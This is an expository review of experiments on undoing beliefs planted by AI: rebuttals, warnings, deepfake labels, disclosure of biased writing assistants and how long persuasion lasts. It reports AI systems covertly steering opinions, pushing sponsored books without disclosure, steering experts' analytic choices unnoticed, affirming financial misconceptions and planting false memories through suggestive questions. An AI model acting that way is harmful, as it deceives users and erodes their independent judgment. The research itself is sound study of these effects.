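Two results from the later work suggest limits to the danger. GPT-5.2, a more recent model, almost entirely refused to argue for the conspiracy theories. And when participants wrote mock social media posts, conversations against a theory greatly improved the posts, while misleading conversations had little effect. People may therefore pass on less of a false belief than they hold. This would not have helped Dana's governors, because Dana pasted the chatbot's answer into the file without rewriting it.

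### Discrediting the AI as well as the claim

Costello and colleagues always gave the notice about the AI and the rebuttal together. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested a similar pair of measures separately and together in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*. In two experiments, 1,223 Americans read either a text that was neutral or unrelated, or an article in favour of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. The researchers created the article by editing arguments from ChatGPT, as someone trying to mislead people might do.

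In the second experiment, the article contained seven misleading arguments with invented evidence, such as a professor's finding of a 30% rise in innovation and patents, presented at a conference that does not exist. Some participants first read a 301-word passage explaining that AI text is unreliable because AI tools pick up human biases and make up statistics and experts, and because people can use them to deceive. Others read a 77-word rebuttal after the article, which said that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading and the evidence largely incorrect, and listed some standard criticisms of the policy. One group read both. After a one-minute word puzzle, everyone rated statements such as the claim that lower taxes on corporations and high earners would benefit all of society.

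The table shows how much more each group agreed with the article's view than people who read only its neutral introduction did. The figures were calculated from the published test statistics.

| What people read | Difference from control, in standard deviations | Share of the article's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Article only | 0.85 | 100% |
| Warning about AI, then article | 0.60 | 70% |
| Article, then rebuttal | 0.48 | 57% |
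| Warning, article and rebuttal | 0.20 | 24% |

The rebuttal clearly reduced the article's influence but left more than half of it in place. The warning alone had no statistically reliable effect, although the difference between the warning and the rebuttal was not reliable either. Using both reduced the article's influence more than using either alone.

Spearing and colleagues conclude that the combination eliminated the article's influence, but their data are less decisive than that. The remaining effect of 0.20 standard deviations was not distinguishable from zero. However, each group had only about 100 people, and the true effect could be anywhere from zero to nearly half a standard deviation. The upper end of that range would be over half of the original effect. Their Bayesian test favoured "no effect" over "some effect" by about two to one, which is weak evidence.

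The rebuttal was also not very good. It was short and did not answer the seven arguments one by one, whereas the correcting model in the conspiracy studies went point by point. A fuller answer might have removed more of the article's effect. But some of the rebuttal's effect may have come from its general criticisms of trickle-down economics, which could have moved people who had never seen the article. The study had no group that read only the rebuttal, so we can't tell how much.

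In both experiments, the warning alone lowered people's trust in AI-generated information in general but didn't reliably reduce how much they relied on this particular article. Spearing and colleagues suspect that readers became more sceptical but didn't know enough economics to see what was wrong with the arguments. Such readers have a reason to doubt the article but nothing to replace it with. The rebuttal supplies some of what is missing, and the earlier warning makes the rebuttal easier to believe, which would explain why the warning helps a rebuttal despite doing so little by itself. The trust scores fit this account, since the warning and rebuttal together lowered trust in AI about twice as much as the warning alone.

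The first experiment also tested a weaker message, ChatGPT's standard disclaimer that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. Among participants who saw the disclaimer after the article, about 90% of the article's effect remained, much the same as among those who read a 174-word warning beforehand. Whether the byline named ChatGPT or a human author made no reliable difference in either experiment, so people weren't discounting the article because a machine had written it.

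The more detailed warning came before the article, so it wasn't a later correction. Someone who discovers an AI's error usually has to discredit the AI after people have seen its claims. Spearing and colleagues cite earlier work in which discrediting a human or media source afterwards reduced people's reliance on it, but they didn't test this for an AI.

People may also rebut false claims themselves if they have an easy way to check them. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which the communication researchers Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar had 477 people put a health question to a chatbot that gave false answers, for instance that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. A small icon warning of possible errors did not lower trust in the chatbot. Trust fell only among people who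 clicked a button to see whether evidence supported the answer. Nearly half of those who had the button clicked it. They may have been more doubtful to begin with, so it is hard to say how checking would affect people who didn't click.

### Reputations after a fact-check

All these experiments measured belief in a claim. A false claim about a person can also change how people feel about that person, and a rebuttal may not undo that change. Michael Hameleers, a communication researcher at the University of Amsterdam, and three colleagues studied this in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026). They used deepfakes, which are videos in which AI makes real people appear to say things they never said.

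*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study that surveyed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands three times within a week in 2021. Some Americans watched a faked speech in which Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, seemed to sympathise with the people who had stormed the US Capitol. Some Dutch participants watched a faked tirade against immigrants by Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat. Others watched genuine speeches. Some of the viewers then read a news-style fact-check that refuted the statements point by point.

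Viewers in both countries found the fakes much less believable than the real speeches, and the fact-check lowered belief further. Their opinion of the politicians still fell, and the fact-check did nothing to restore it. The drop was largest among people who already supported the politician. In the American sample, watching the video a second time further damaged Pelosi's reputation but did not make the video more believable.

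The last result helps explain why the fact-check failed. Most viewers had doubted the video from the start, so the fact-check had little belief to correct. The harm must have come about in some other way, perhaps simply from seeing Pelosi, a familiar politician, appear to say something repellent. Viewers would still have seen that even after learning she never said it.

Hameleers and colleagues chose extreme statements and used voice actors, and a more plausible fake might work differently. If more people believed the fake, a fact-check would have more to correct. Fact-checks of faked scandal videos have sometimes repaired most of the harm to a politician, so lasting damage is possible but has to be tested for. In Hameleers and colleagues' experiment, people's opinions of Pelosi and Buma had largely recovered by the end of the week even without a fact-check. A researcher who measured only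 then would have found little harm and might have credited the fact-check for the recovery.

### What weakens an AI corrector

A second AI is an attractive way to deliver rebuttals because it can respond to each person's own reasons and doesn't tire. Its success depends partly on what people think of it. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this with 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that a government's budget works like a household's. No earlier AI had planted these views. ChatGPT had three rounds of conversation to change each person's mind and was instructed to stay truthful.

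Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards sources on the other side of politics. In the strongest version, they also saw a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from the party they opposed. On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points among people who had read nothing beforehand and by 0.86 among those who had read the strongest version. The strongest version therefore reduced persuasion by 28%, with a margin of error from 16% to 40%. The share of people who completely reversed their view was 34.4% in the first group and 22.1% in the second.

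These participants wrote more than the others and argued back more, which looks like people defending their side against an opponent. People were easier to persuade after a milder message, that ChatGPT has biases which AI companies try to correct, than after the partisan ones. In the trickle-down experiments, general doubts about AI text did little to weaken the article's effect. The two designs differ in many ways, but being told an AI is biased against you seems to matter more than being told it is unreliable.

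Even after the strongest message, nearly three quarters of the persuasion remained. The same suspicion would presumably weaken a misleading AI as well, which would protect people. But someone who trusts a chatbot, accepts a false claim from it, and then hears that AI systems favour the other party will resist the second AI's correction with a suspicion they didn't have when they accepted the original claim.

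People also consider how accurate a corrector is supposed to be. In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026) gave 1,372 people across two studies a false claim about gun control, followed by a correction from an automated fact-checker. When the researchers described the checker as 67% accurate, which is about what people expect of such systems, participants kept believing the claim to the extent that it suited their existing views. When the researchers described it as 97% accurate, those views mattered less.

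Amaddio and colleagues treat this as a bias, but two perfectly reasonable readers would show much the same pattern. Suppose one thinks a claim is 80% likely to be true, the other thinks 20%, and a checker labels it false. If the checker is right 67% of the time, for true and false claims alike, it is about twice as likely to label a false claim false as a true one. Its verdict therefore halves each reader's odds that the claim is true, leaving them at about 66% and 11%. If the checker is right 97% of the time, its verdict divides those odds by about 32, leaving the readers at about 11% and 1%. They end up 55 percentage points apart with the weaker checker and 10 with the stronger one.

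People's prior views also affected how reliable they thought the checker was, especially after the researchers had told them it was not very accurate. This effect is harder to defend on these grounds. A checker with a mediocre record may therefore lose credibility with the people it needs to persuade. Stating a high accuracy helps only if the figure is true and people have some reason to believe it.

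An AI may not correct a false belief unless someone tells it to. *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (Ross, So and Lo, 2026) studied misconceptions about money, again ones that participants already held. In one experiment, some participants used an LLM instructed to correct the misconception, and others used an LLM instructed only to discuss it. A third group wrote down their own reasons for the belief, and a fourth did an unrelated task.

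On a scale from −100 to 100, the LLM with instructions to correct lowered belief by 49 points compared with the unrelated task. The LLM that only discussed the misconception made no difference on average, but 27.6% of people moved at least five points further towards the misconception after the discussion, compared with 10.8% after the unrelated task. Since the average hardly changed, other people must have moved the opposite way. Writing down one's reasons alone also made a shift towards the misconception more likely, though less so than the discussion, with a rate of just under 20%. This recalls the firefighter experiment, where explaining a belief helped it to survive.

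The model's inconsistency may be part of the reason. When Ross, So and Lo repeatedly asked GPT-4o how far it agreed with common financial misconceptions, it agreed with several of them on average, and its answers to the same question could change from agreement to disagreement. The model may have confirmed some participants' mistakes, and other participants may have taken a polite discussion as a sign that their belief was respectable.

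The level of an LLM's arguments also affects how well it corrects people. In a further experiment, every participant talked to an LLM instructed to correct them, but the researchers varied how sophisticated its arguments were. Arguments at the person's own level lowered the misconception by 54 points. Arguments well below that level lowered it by only about half as much, and people found the AI less competent. Arguments above that level did no worse than the matched ones. Simplifying all corrections could therefore make them less effective for better-informed readers.

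GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may need less prompting, at least with well-known falsehoods. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia when reporters tested them, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. But a chatbot can recognise propaganda that fact-checkers have already written about, and they don't write about private matters such as the damp in Dana's basement.

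## Experiments that disclose the source or its bias

To rebut a claim, someone has to know what is wrong with it, and in the case of Dana's basement nobody knew until the surveyor found the pipe. Disclosing the source takes much less knowledge. Anyone could have told Dana that chatbots are poor judges of damp, and a company can attach that message to every answer its model gives. Lawmakers also like disclosure. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires people who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that the result is artificial. Whether disclosure undoes an AI's influence seems to depend on what people took from the AI.

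### A writing assistant that takes sides

Sterling Williams-Ceci, a doctoral student at Cornell University, and five colleagues studied a kind of influence that can work without false claims. In *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026), they report two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote short essays on public issues, many with an LLM that offered to finish their sentences. They preregistered both experiments, filing their plans before they collected the data.

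In the first experiment in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 participants wrote about standardised tests in schools. One group wrote unaided. Another saw suggestions of about 24 words that always favoured testing, generated by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and could accept them by pressing tab. A third group read a fixed list of the model's arguments and then wrote without help. Afterwards everyone gave their opinion in a survey that included unrelated topics to keep them from guessing the study's purpose.

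The opinion scale ran from 1 for "no" to 5 for "yes", with 3 for "not sure", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. People who wrote with the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than people who wrote alone, a difference of a little under an eighth of the scale. The misleading conversations in the studies by Costello and colleagues moved people by about the same share of a 100-point scale, but those were whole conversations designed to persuade.

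About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, and their opinions shifted too. Because they chose to ignore the suggestions, they may differ from the others. But presumably most of them disagreed with the suggestions, which makes the shift harder to dismiss.

The assistant also shifted people's attitudes more than the fixed list did. In the abstract, which appears in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, the researchers cautiously conclude that the effect does not come only from having biased information more readily in mind. However, people with the assistant had to judge the arguments one at a time while deciding what to write next, whereas people with the list could skim it. Closer reading might account for some of the difference.

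In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Some had a writing assistant that used GPT-4 to suggest text, which leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. When one participant typed "In my view," about the death penalty, the assistant suggested saying that it should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. People with the assistant moved from their earlier opinions towards its position, while people without it did not change their opinions.

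About three quarters of the people who had used the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most participants firmly denied that it had affected their thinking.

### Telling people before and after

In the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and debriefed others right after. Neither message reduced the shift. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* quotes Mor Naaman, a Cornell professor on the team, as saying that "nothing helped".

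Accounts of the message's wording differ, so it is unclear how severe a test this was. Naaman describes a message about bias, while Science News compares it to ChatGPT's standard disclaimer, which is much weaker than telling people that the assistant has just been arguing for one side. By either account, the message did not answer the assistant's arguments.

Unlike a rebuttal, a statement that an assistant was biased contains no argument about fracking, so it should not change the opinions of people who never used the assistant. This experiment therefore avoids one problem that complicates the rebuttal studies, and the unaided writers are a fair comparison for the debriefed ones. By that comparison, nearly all of the assistant's effect remained after the debriefing.

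The 1,097 participants were spread over several groups, so the study could have missed a small reduction in the effect. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that neither message "made any dent", but also said, more carefully, that telling people about the bias did not reliably reduce its influence.

A more specific disclosure did change some people's minds in a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored, then asked 2,012 people to choose a book with either a search engine or a chatbot. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to push the sponsored books, 61.2% of its users chose one, compared with 22.4% of search engine users. Participants could then keep their book or take a dollar instead, and about a third kept the book. The researchers then revealed what they had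 done, named the sponsored books and offered the same choice again.

The share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points among those the chatbot had tried to persuade, and by 1.2 points among search users. In the chatbot group, roughly one in seven of those who had kept a book gave it up. This average includes people who had resisted the chatbot and chosen an unsponsored book, so the drop among those it had steered may have been larger. But keeping a book is weaker evidence of lasting influence than keeping a belief, because a book can be worth reading even if the chatbot had a hidden motive for recommending it.

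Telling people about the promotion at the start had little effect. In another version, the researchers warned people that the chatbot would promote certain books and labeled each one "Sponsored". In that version, 55.5% of people chose a sponsored book, and the difference from 61.2% was not statistically reliable.

### Confessions that never happened

Unlike an argument, a video confession is worthless as evidence if it is fake, so anyone who knows it is fake should ignore it. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) ran three preregistered experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, to test whether people do.

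In the first two experiments, Americans watched a minute of what looked like secret filming in a bar, in which a fictional local official called John Carter admitted taking a bribe. The researchers had used software to put one actor's face on another's body. These two experiments also had a control group, who watched a version in which the noise of a slot machine drowned out the incriminating words. In the third experiment, British participants watched an AI-generated video of Amelia Palmer, a fictional vegan influencer, confessing that someone had seen her eating meat.

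Before the video, some participants read that "this video has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video", followed by a short explanation of "deepfake". In the second experiment, others read only a general reminder that deepfake videos exist. After watching the video, everyone rated whether the person was guilty on a scale from −3 to +3, where 0 meant "impossible to say". They also rated whether the video was a deepfake and explained both answers in their own words.

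| What people saw in the second experiment | Average rating of guilt |
|---|---|
| Confession drowned out by noise | −0.29 |
| Fake confession, no warning | 2.14 |
| Fake confession, general warning about deepfakes | 0.73 |
| Fake confession, warning about this video | 0.62 |

The fake confession raised the rating by 2.43 points when viewers got no warning and by 0.91 points when the warning named that video, so about 37% of the effect remained despite the warning. This figure is rough because only 34 people received that warning, but disclosure worked much better here than it did with the writing assistant.

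Some people may not have believed the warning, so Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at the warned viewers who said afterwards that they thought the video was fake. They also used the written explanations to count how many people judged the person guilty because of what was in the video. The last column of this table is the result for all the warned viewers minus the result for those who believed the warning.

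| Warned viewers who relied on the fake confession | Believed it was fake | Did not believe it was fake |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment (bribe) | 28 of 52 (54%) | 12 of 23 (52%) |
| Second experiment (bribe, either warning) | 21 of 47 (45%) | 20 of 27 (74%) |
| Third experiment (eating meat) | 15 of 30 (50%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |

Across the three experiments, half of those who believed the video was fake still used it to find the person guilty, compared with 64% of those who did not believe it was fake. Among people who received no warning, 87% did so. Disbelief in the warning therefore explains only part of its failure. However, the believers and disbelievers were not randomly assigned groups, and people who accept a warning may be more careful in general.

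It is odd to call a confession fake and still rely on it to judge someone guilty, but the experiment may have encouraged this. John Carter does not exist, and viewers knew almost nothing about him beyond the video. Some may have treated it as part of a story they had been asked to judge, as filmgoers judge a character. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule this out, although no viewer's written answer suggested such confusion. Viewers were also asked about guilt just before they were asked whether the video was a deepfake, and some may not have thought about the warning until the second question.

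In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. Participants read about a hit-and-run crash, and most then watched a deepfake of a witness who named a local politician as the driver. The warning was blunter, stating that somebody had flagged the video as a deepfake and that its content was therefore likely to be false. Warned viewers thought the politician less likely to be guilty than unwarned viewers did, but still more likely than people who had not seen the video did.

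In the second of these experiments, some viewers also heard that the witness had convictions for fraud. Together, the warning and this information only about halved the video's effect, compared with an unwarned group who heard that the witness was a respected doctor. Spearing and colleagues suggest that rejecting the accusation leaves a gap in the story, because nobody else was named as the driver, but they did not test this by offering viewers another suspect. Psychologists explained the warehouse paint result the same way.

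All these warnings came before the video, so none was a later correction. A warning should be more effective beforehand, because people can discount what they see from the start. The results therefore give little reason to expect that the same words would work better afterwards.

### Labels on arguments and on pictures

Labels about who wrote a text have had even less effect than the warnings about deepfakes. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing. On average, the messages raised support by 9.74 points out of 100.

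The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, with a margin of error from −1.73 to 1.96. At most, the label might have removed a little under a fifth of the effect. Readers had noticed the label, since 94.6% of those who saw it believed that an AI had written the message. But the label came with the message, not after it, so the experiment did not test whether later disclosure can undo a belief. The label also called the AI an expert, and the researchers had corrected factual errors in the text by hand, so readers who learned that an AI wrote it had no particular reason to think less of the arguments.

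Labels work better on misleading images. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with AI-generated images that journalists or fact-checkers had flagged as misleading. Labels lowered belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. In the first, a label saying only that AI had generated the image lowered belief by 0.14, and one calling the image manipulated lowered it by 0.27. In the second, a label mentioning both AI and the risk of being misled lowered belief by 0.34.

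These results are easier to reconcile if we consider how much the content's value as evidence depends on its source. A photograph is evidence of an event because a camera was there. If an AI made the picture, it isn't evidence of the event, so a label disclosing this comes close to rebutting the content itself. An argument for paying student athletes is equally strong whoever wrote it, so a label saying an AI wrote it doesn't rebut it.

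### Why disclosure may fail where a rebuttal works

The same distinction gives people a good reason not to change their minds. Suppose a teacher hears a good argument for standardised tests from a colleague and then learns that the colleague's wife sells them. The teacher should stop relying on the colleague's word and look for arguments on the other side, but the argument is no worse than it was before. Similarly, someone who found the assistant's points convincing may sensibly keep some of the opinion after learning about the bias.

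This would account for the null results with essays and policy messages, where people mostly received reasons, and for the better results with pictures and confessions, where they relied on the source. It can't be the whole explanation, because some influence survived even when people knew that a confession was fake. None of these studies tested it directly, for example by disclosing the same bias to people who had read strong arguments and people who had read weak ones.

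Another possibility is that disclosure gives people no specific belief to discard. Dana learned from the surveyor's letter which belief to drop and why, but a writer who learns that her assistant favoured testing does not learn which of her thoughts came from it or which of them is wrong. A fair test would have people write with a biased assistant, then give some of them a disclosure and others a rebuttal of its arguments. Williams-Ceci and her colleagues did not include a rebuttal, and the trickle-down experiments found no reliable difference between a rebuttal and a warning about AI. In the study by Costello and colleagues, the correcting model also lowered belief when there were few false claims to discard, so having a specific false claim to discard may not be essential.

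People who write with an assistant also put its arguments into their own words. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had written about whether social media is good for society with an assistant that favoured one side, and replayed their writing sessions during the interviews. The writers often started judging suggestions before they had worked out their own ideas, then developed the ideas they had been given. They felt in full control because they could always edit the text.

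In logs of 1,291 sessions, the topics in the suggestions strongly predicted the topics in the finished essays, even after the researchers controlled for text that people had accepted directly. The logs can't prove that the suggestions caused this, since the assistant also responded to what people had already typed. The comparison with the fixed list is better evidence, and it suggests that writing with an assistant influences people more than reading its arguments alone. It doesn't show that this extra influence is harder to undo, because the researchers didn't debrief the people who read the list.

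Williams-Ceci mentions three ways in which writing might change an opinion, and they have different implications for a debriefing. First, people may feel uneasy when their opinion does not match what they have just written, and adjust the opinion. Second, they may infer what they think from their own essay, much as a stranger would. A debriefing ought to help in both cases, because it offers the assistant's steering as another explanation for the essay. Third, writing may bring arguments for one side to mind and crowd out the others. Learning where the arguments came from would not bring the others back. The failure of the debriefing fits the third account best, but it does not rule out the first two, because people who think they wrote freely will not accept that the assistant steered them. The experiments did not try to separate these mechanisms.

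People do not notice that an AI has changed their views, and even experts can miss it. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists analyse data with an AI agent and make a policy recommendation. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated its talking points, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. People who do not think an AI influenced them have no reason to correct for its bias when they learn about it.

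Researchers have measured this lack of awareness several times, but they have not tested whether removing it would make a disclosure work. The second writing experiment could have tested this, because the researchers had each person's opinion from weeks earlier and could have shown people how much their opinions had changed before asking again. The 1975 process debriefing, which worked better than the plain one, came closer to this because it told people what might be happening in their minds.

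### The case for telling people anyway

Disclosure can be worthwhile even if opinions stay the same. A shopper may want to know that a chatbot is working for a seller, even if she still keeps the book it recommended. In an experiment by Salvi and colleagues, fewer than a quarter of people noticed any bias when the chatbot promoted sponsored books without saying so. The researchers also scored how accurately people could name the promoted books, counting those who noticed no bias as zero. Labels raised the average score from 17.9% to 35.1%, though many people still missed the bias.

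A disclosure may also change how people use an AI. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, asked 149 people in India and the United States to write with an AI assistant. Before writing, some saw a bar chart of values attributed to the AI, based on GPT-4o's answers to 15 survey questions. Seeing the chart reduced the AI-written share of the final essay by an average of 20%. People who saw only the AI's values also wrote more distinctive essays, but those who saw the AI's values next to their own did not. Gao and colleagues measured what people wrote, not what they came to believe. People in the Cornell experiment shifted their opinions even when they accepted no suggestions, so using less of an AI's text may not prevent such shifts.

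The strongest practical argument for disclosure is that it might change what people do next. The warning in the trickle-down experiments lowered trust in AI text and made a later rebuttal more effective, and a disclosure might also prompt people to check for themselves. If Dana had learned that the chatbot was unreliable, she might have kept her view about groundwater but called a surveyor before asking the chatbot about the roof. None of these studies tested whether people were more careful with their next question.

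Lower trust can also spread to trustworthy material. The general warning about deepfakes reduced ratings of guilt for the genuine recording of the bribe from 2.18 to 1.49, even though it didn't make people more likely to call that recording fake. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against general warnings for this reason. Specific warnings can also reduce trust too broadly. In the hit-and-run experiments, people who had read that the video was a deepfake also trusted the narrator's introduction to it less.

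Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would work better if it appeared next to each suggestion as people read it. The "Sponsored" labels appeared next to each promoted book and changed little, which is not encouraging, though choosing a book is a different task from forming an opinion. Naaman writes down his thoughts before he asks an AI for help, so that he knows where the first idea came from. This would leave less influence for a disclosure to undo and give him a record of his earlier opinion to compare with the later one.

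## Follow-up studies of how long beliefs and corrections last

Most of the results so far come from questions people answered in the same session as the misleading material. Dana's governors might not vote on the membrane for another month. By then her memory of both the chatbot's answer and the surveyor's letter will have weakened, and what she tells the governors will depend partly on which memory has weakened faster.

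### Two effects fading at once

Suppose, as before, that the chatbot's answer raises belief in groundwater by 30 points. The surveyor's letter immediately removes 24 of them, leaving 6. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the letter would not change the minds of people who never saw the chatbot's answer. If the answer's effect then shrinks by 10% a week and the letter's by 30%, after t weeks

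what survives = 30 × 0.9^t − 24 × 0.7^t.

| Weeks after the letter | Effect of the answer (U − N) | Effect of the letter (U − C) | What survives (C − N) | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 24.0 | 6.0 | 20% |
| 1 | 27.0 | 16.8 | 10.2 | 38% |
| 4 | 19.7 | 5.8 | 13.9 | 71% |
| 8 | 12.9 | 1.4 | 11.5 | 89% |
| 12 | 8.5 | 0.3 | 8.1 | 96% |

Among people who read the letter, the false belief more than doubles in the first month, though nobody has repeated it. This return is called belief regression. The belief later weakens again because the original influence is fading, but the share of that influence that survives the correction keeps rising. By week 12, people who read the letter believe the groundwater claim almost as much as people who were misled and never read it. A researcher who tested everyone only on the first day would have reported that the letter removed 80% of the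 effect.

If both effects faded at the same rate, the surviving share would stay at 20%. If the letter's effect faded more slowly, Dana's group would soon believe the groundwater claim less than people who had never seen the chatbot's answer. That can happen only if the letter contains evidence that would persuade even people who hadn't seen the answer, as real rebuttals often do.

Researchers have mostly measured one of these rates or the other, in different people and on different topics.

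### How long an AI's influence lasts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of how long AI persuasion lasts. In its first experiment, British adults discussed a political issue with an LLM instructed to win them over to one side. A month later, the researchers compared participants who had talked to GPT-4o with a control group and found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained.

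Some participants instead read a 200-word message that GPT-4o wrote. The message moved people by 6.05 points, compared with 8.80 for a conversation. A month later, the effects were 3.00 and 3.17 points, according to supplementary results from Hackenburg and colleagues, so the conversation's advantage had nearly disappeared. The margins of error allow for a difference of a point or two, but the extra effect of talking rather than reading seems to have faded fastest.

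In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had Americans talk to an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The conversations moved support by nearly four points out of 100, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. The researchers contacted the participants again more than a month later, and 16% did not respond. They estimated that about a third of the change remained, or a quarter on the cautious assumption that all the non-respondents had returned to their original view.

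They got these figures by checking whether the people who moved most during the conversation were still furthest from their starting point a month later. With this method, a careless first answer can look like lasting persuasion. Someone who really rates Harris at 60 but marks 50 at the start will probably mark about 60 both after the conversation and a month later, whatever the AI argued. The researchers adjusted for people's first answers, which reduces but does not remove the problem.

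Comparing the pro-Harris and pro-Trump groups directly avoids this problem and gives a similar figure, 26%, but the follow-up was too small to distinguish it from zero. The results for voting intentions show how noisy these data are. The effect on intending to vote for Harris hardly changed, going from 3.06 percentage points to 2.97, while the effect on intending to vote for Trump fell from 2.22 to 0.04.

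A newer study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), had a much longer follow-up. It compared recent models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional fundraisers. Participants discussed British policies by text without being told whether their partner was a human or an AI. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 of the 4,055 participants in the policy experiments rated the same policies again.

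| Who or what tried to persuade | Delay | Effect at once, in points | Effect later | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first set of conversations | 1 month | 8.80 | 3.17 | 36% |
| GPT-4o, second set of conversations | 1 month | 8.99 | 3.75 | 42% |
| GPT-4o, written message | 1 month | 6.05 | 3.00 | 50% |
| Newer models, conversation | 5 to 10 months | 12.9 | 1.9 | 14% |
| Humans, conversation | 5 to 10 months | 7.3 | 0.4 | 5% |

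The remaining effect of 1.9 points could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3, and the researchers had not preregistered the follow-up. Still, participants' wish to please the researchers doesn't easily explain an effect after so many months. The AI models had also packed their messages with claims, which gave people little time to think of objections. Psychologists often expect opinions formed that way to fade sooner, but the AI's effect lasted at least as well as the humans' did.

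These figures don't fit a constant rate of decay like the one in the basement example. If an effect that fell to 40% in the first month kept falling at that rate, only about 1% would remain after five months (0.4^5 ≈ 0.01). The newer study found about 14% after five to ten months. The models and issues differ, so this is a rough comparison, but it suggests that influence fades quickly at first, then more slowly.

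Actions may be harder to influence for long. In another of the 2026 experiments, participants who had talked to an AI donated considerably more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than those who had talked to a fundraiser. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on how much people gave.

Small studies can make persistence look stronger or weaker than it is. For a master's thesis, *Durable attitude change using active processing*, Sheen (2025) had GPT-3.5 argue for legalising the sale of kidneys. Of the original 632 participants, 499 remained after one week, 449 after seven and 350 after eighteen. Among those who had talked to the chatbot and remained at eighteen weeks, average support had risen from 3.95 to 4.27 on a nine-point scale. Sheen concludes that the conversations changed attitudes long term.

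But a control group had written about their own views instead, and the difference between the groups was statistically significant only immediately afterward and after one week. Sheen also found no significant narrowing of this difference over time. Too few people remained in the study by the end to show whether the influence had lasted or disappeared.

These studies show how long a chatbot's influence on attitudes lasts. The AI argued for opinions that many reasonable people hold, and about 81% of the models' claims in the 2025 experiments were accurate, so false beliefs about facts might fade at a different rate.

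### False memories of a robbery

Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested false beliefs more directly in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews*. They showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. Some then answered 25 questions from an "AI police chatbot", five of which contained false information. In one, it asked about a security camera near where the robbers dropped off their car, although the robbers had come on foot. If a participant agreed there was a camera, the LLM praised the answer and added details.

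The researchers tested everyone's memory right after the interview and again a week later. In the first test, people who had talked to the LLM misremembered an average of 1.82 of the five details, or 36.4%. After a week the figure was 36.8%. Results from the other groups point to a different conclusion than these figures alone, which suggest that none of the influence faded.

| How people were questioned | False memories at once | A week later | Gap from no interview, at once | Gap a week later |
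|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interview | 10.8% | 20.4% | – | – |
| Written survey with the same questions | 21.6% | 29.2% | 10.8 | 8.8 |
| Chatbot with a fixed script | 26.8% | 28.4% | 16.0 | 8.0 |
| Chatbot using an LLM | 36.4% | 36.8% | 25.6 | 16.4 |

People who had no interview made almost twice as many of these errors a week later as they had at first, presumably because their memory of the video had faded. The memory test itself may also have suggested some of the errors. People who had talked to the LLM did 25.6 points worse than this group at first and 16.4 points worse after a week, so about 64% of the LLM's effect remained. With roughly 50 people in each group, the gap after a week could be anywhere from about 7 to 26 points.

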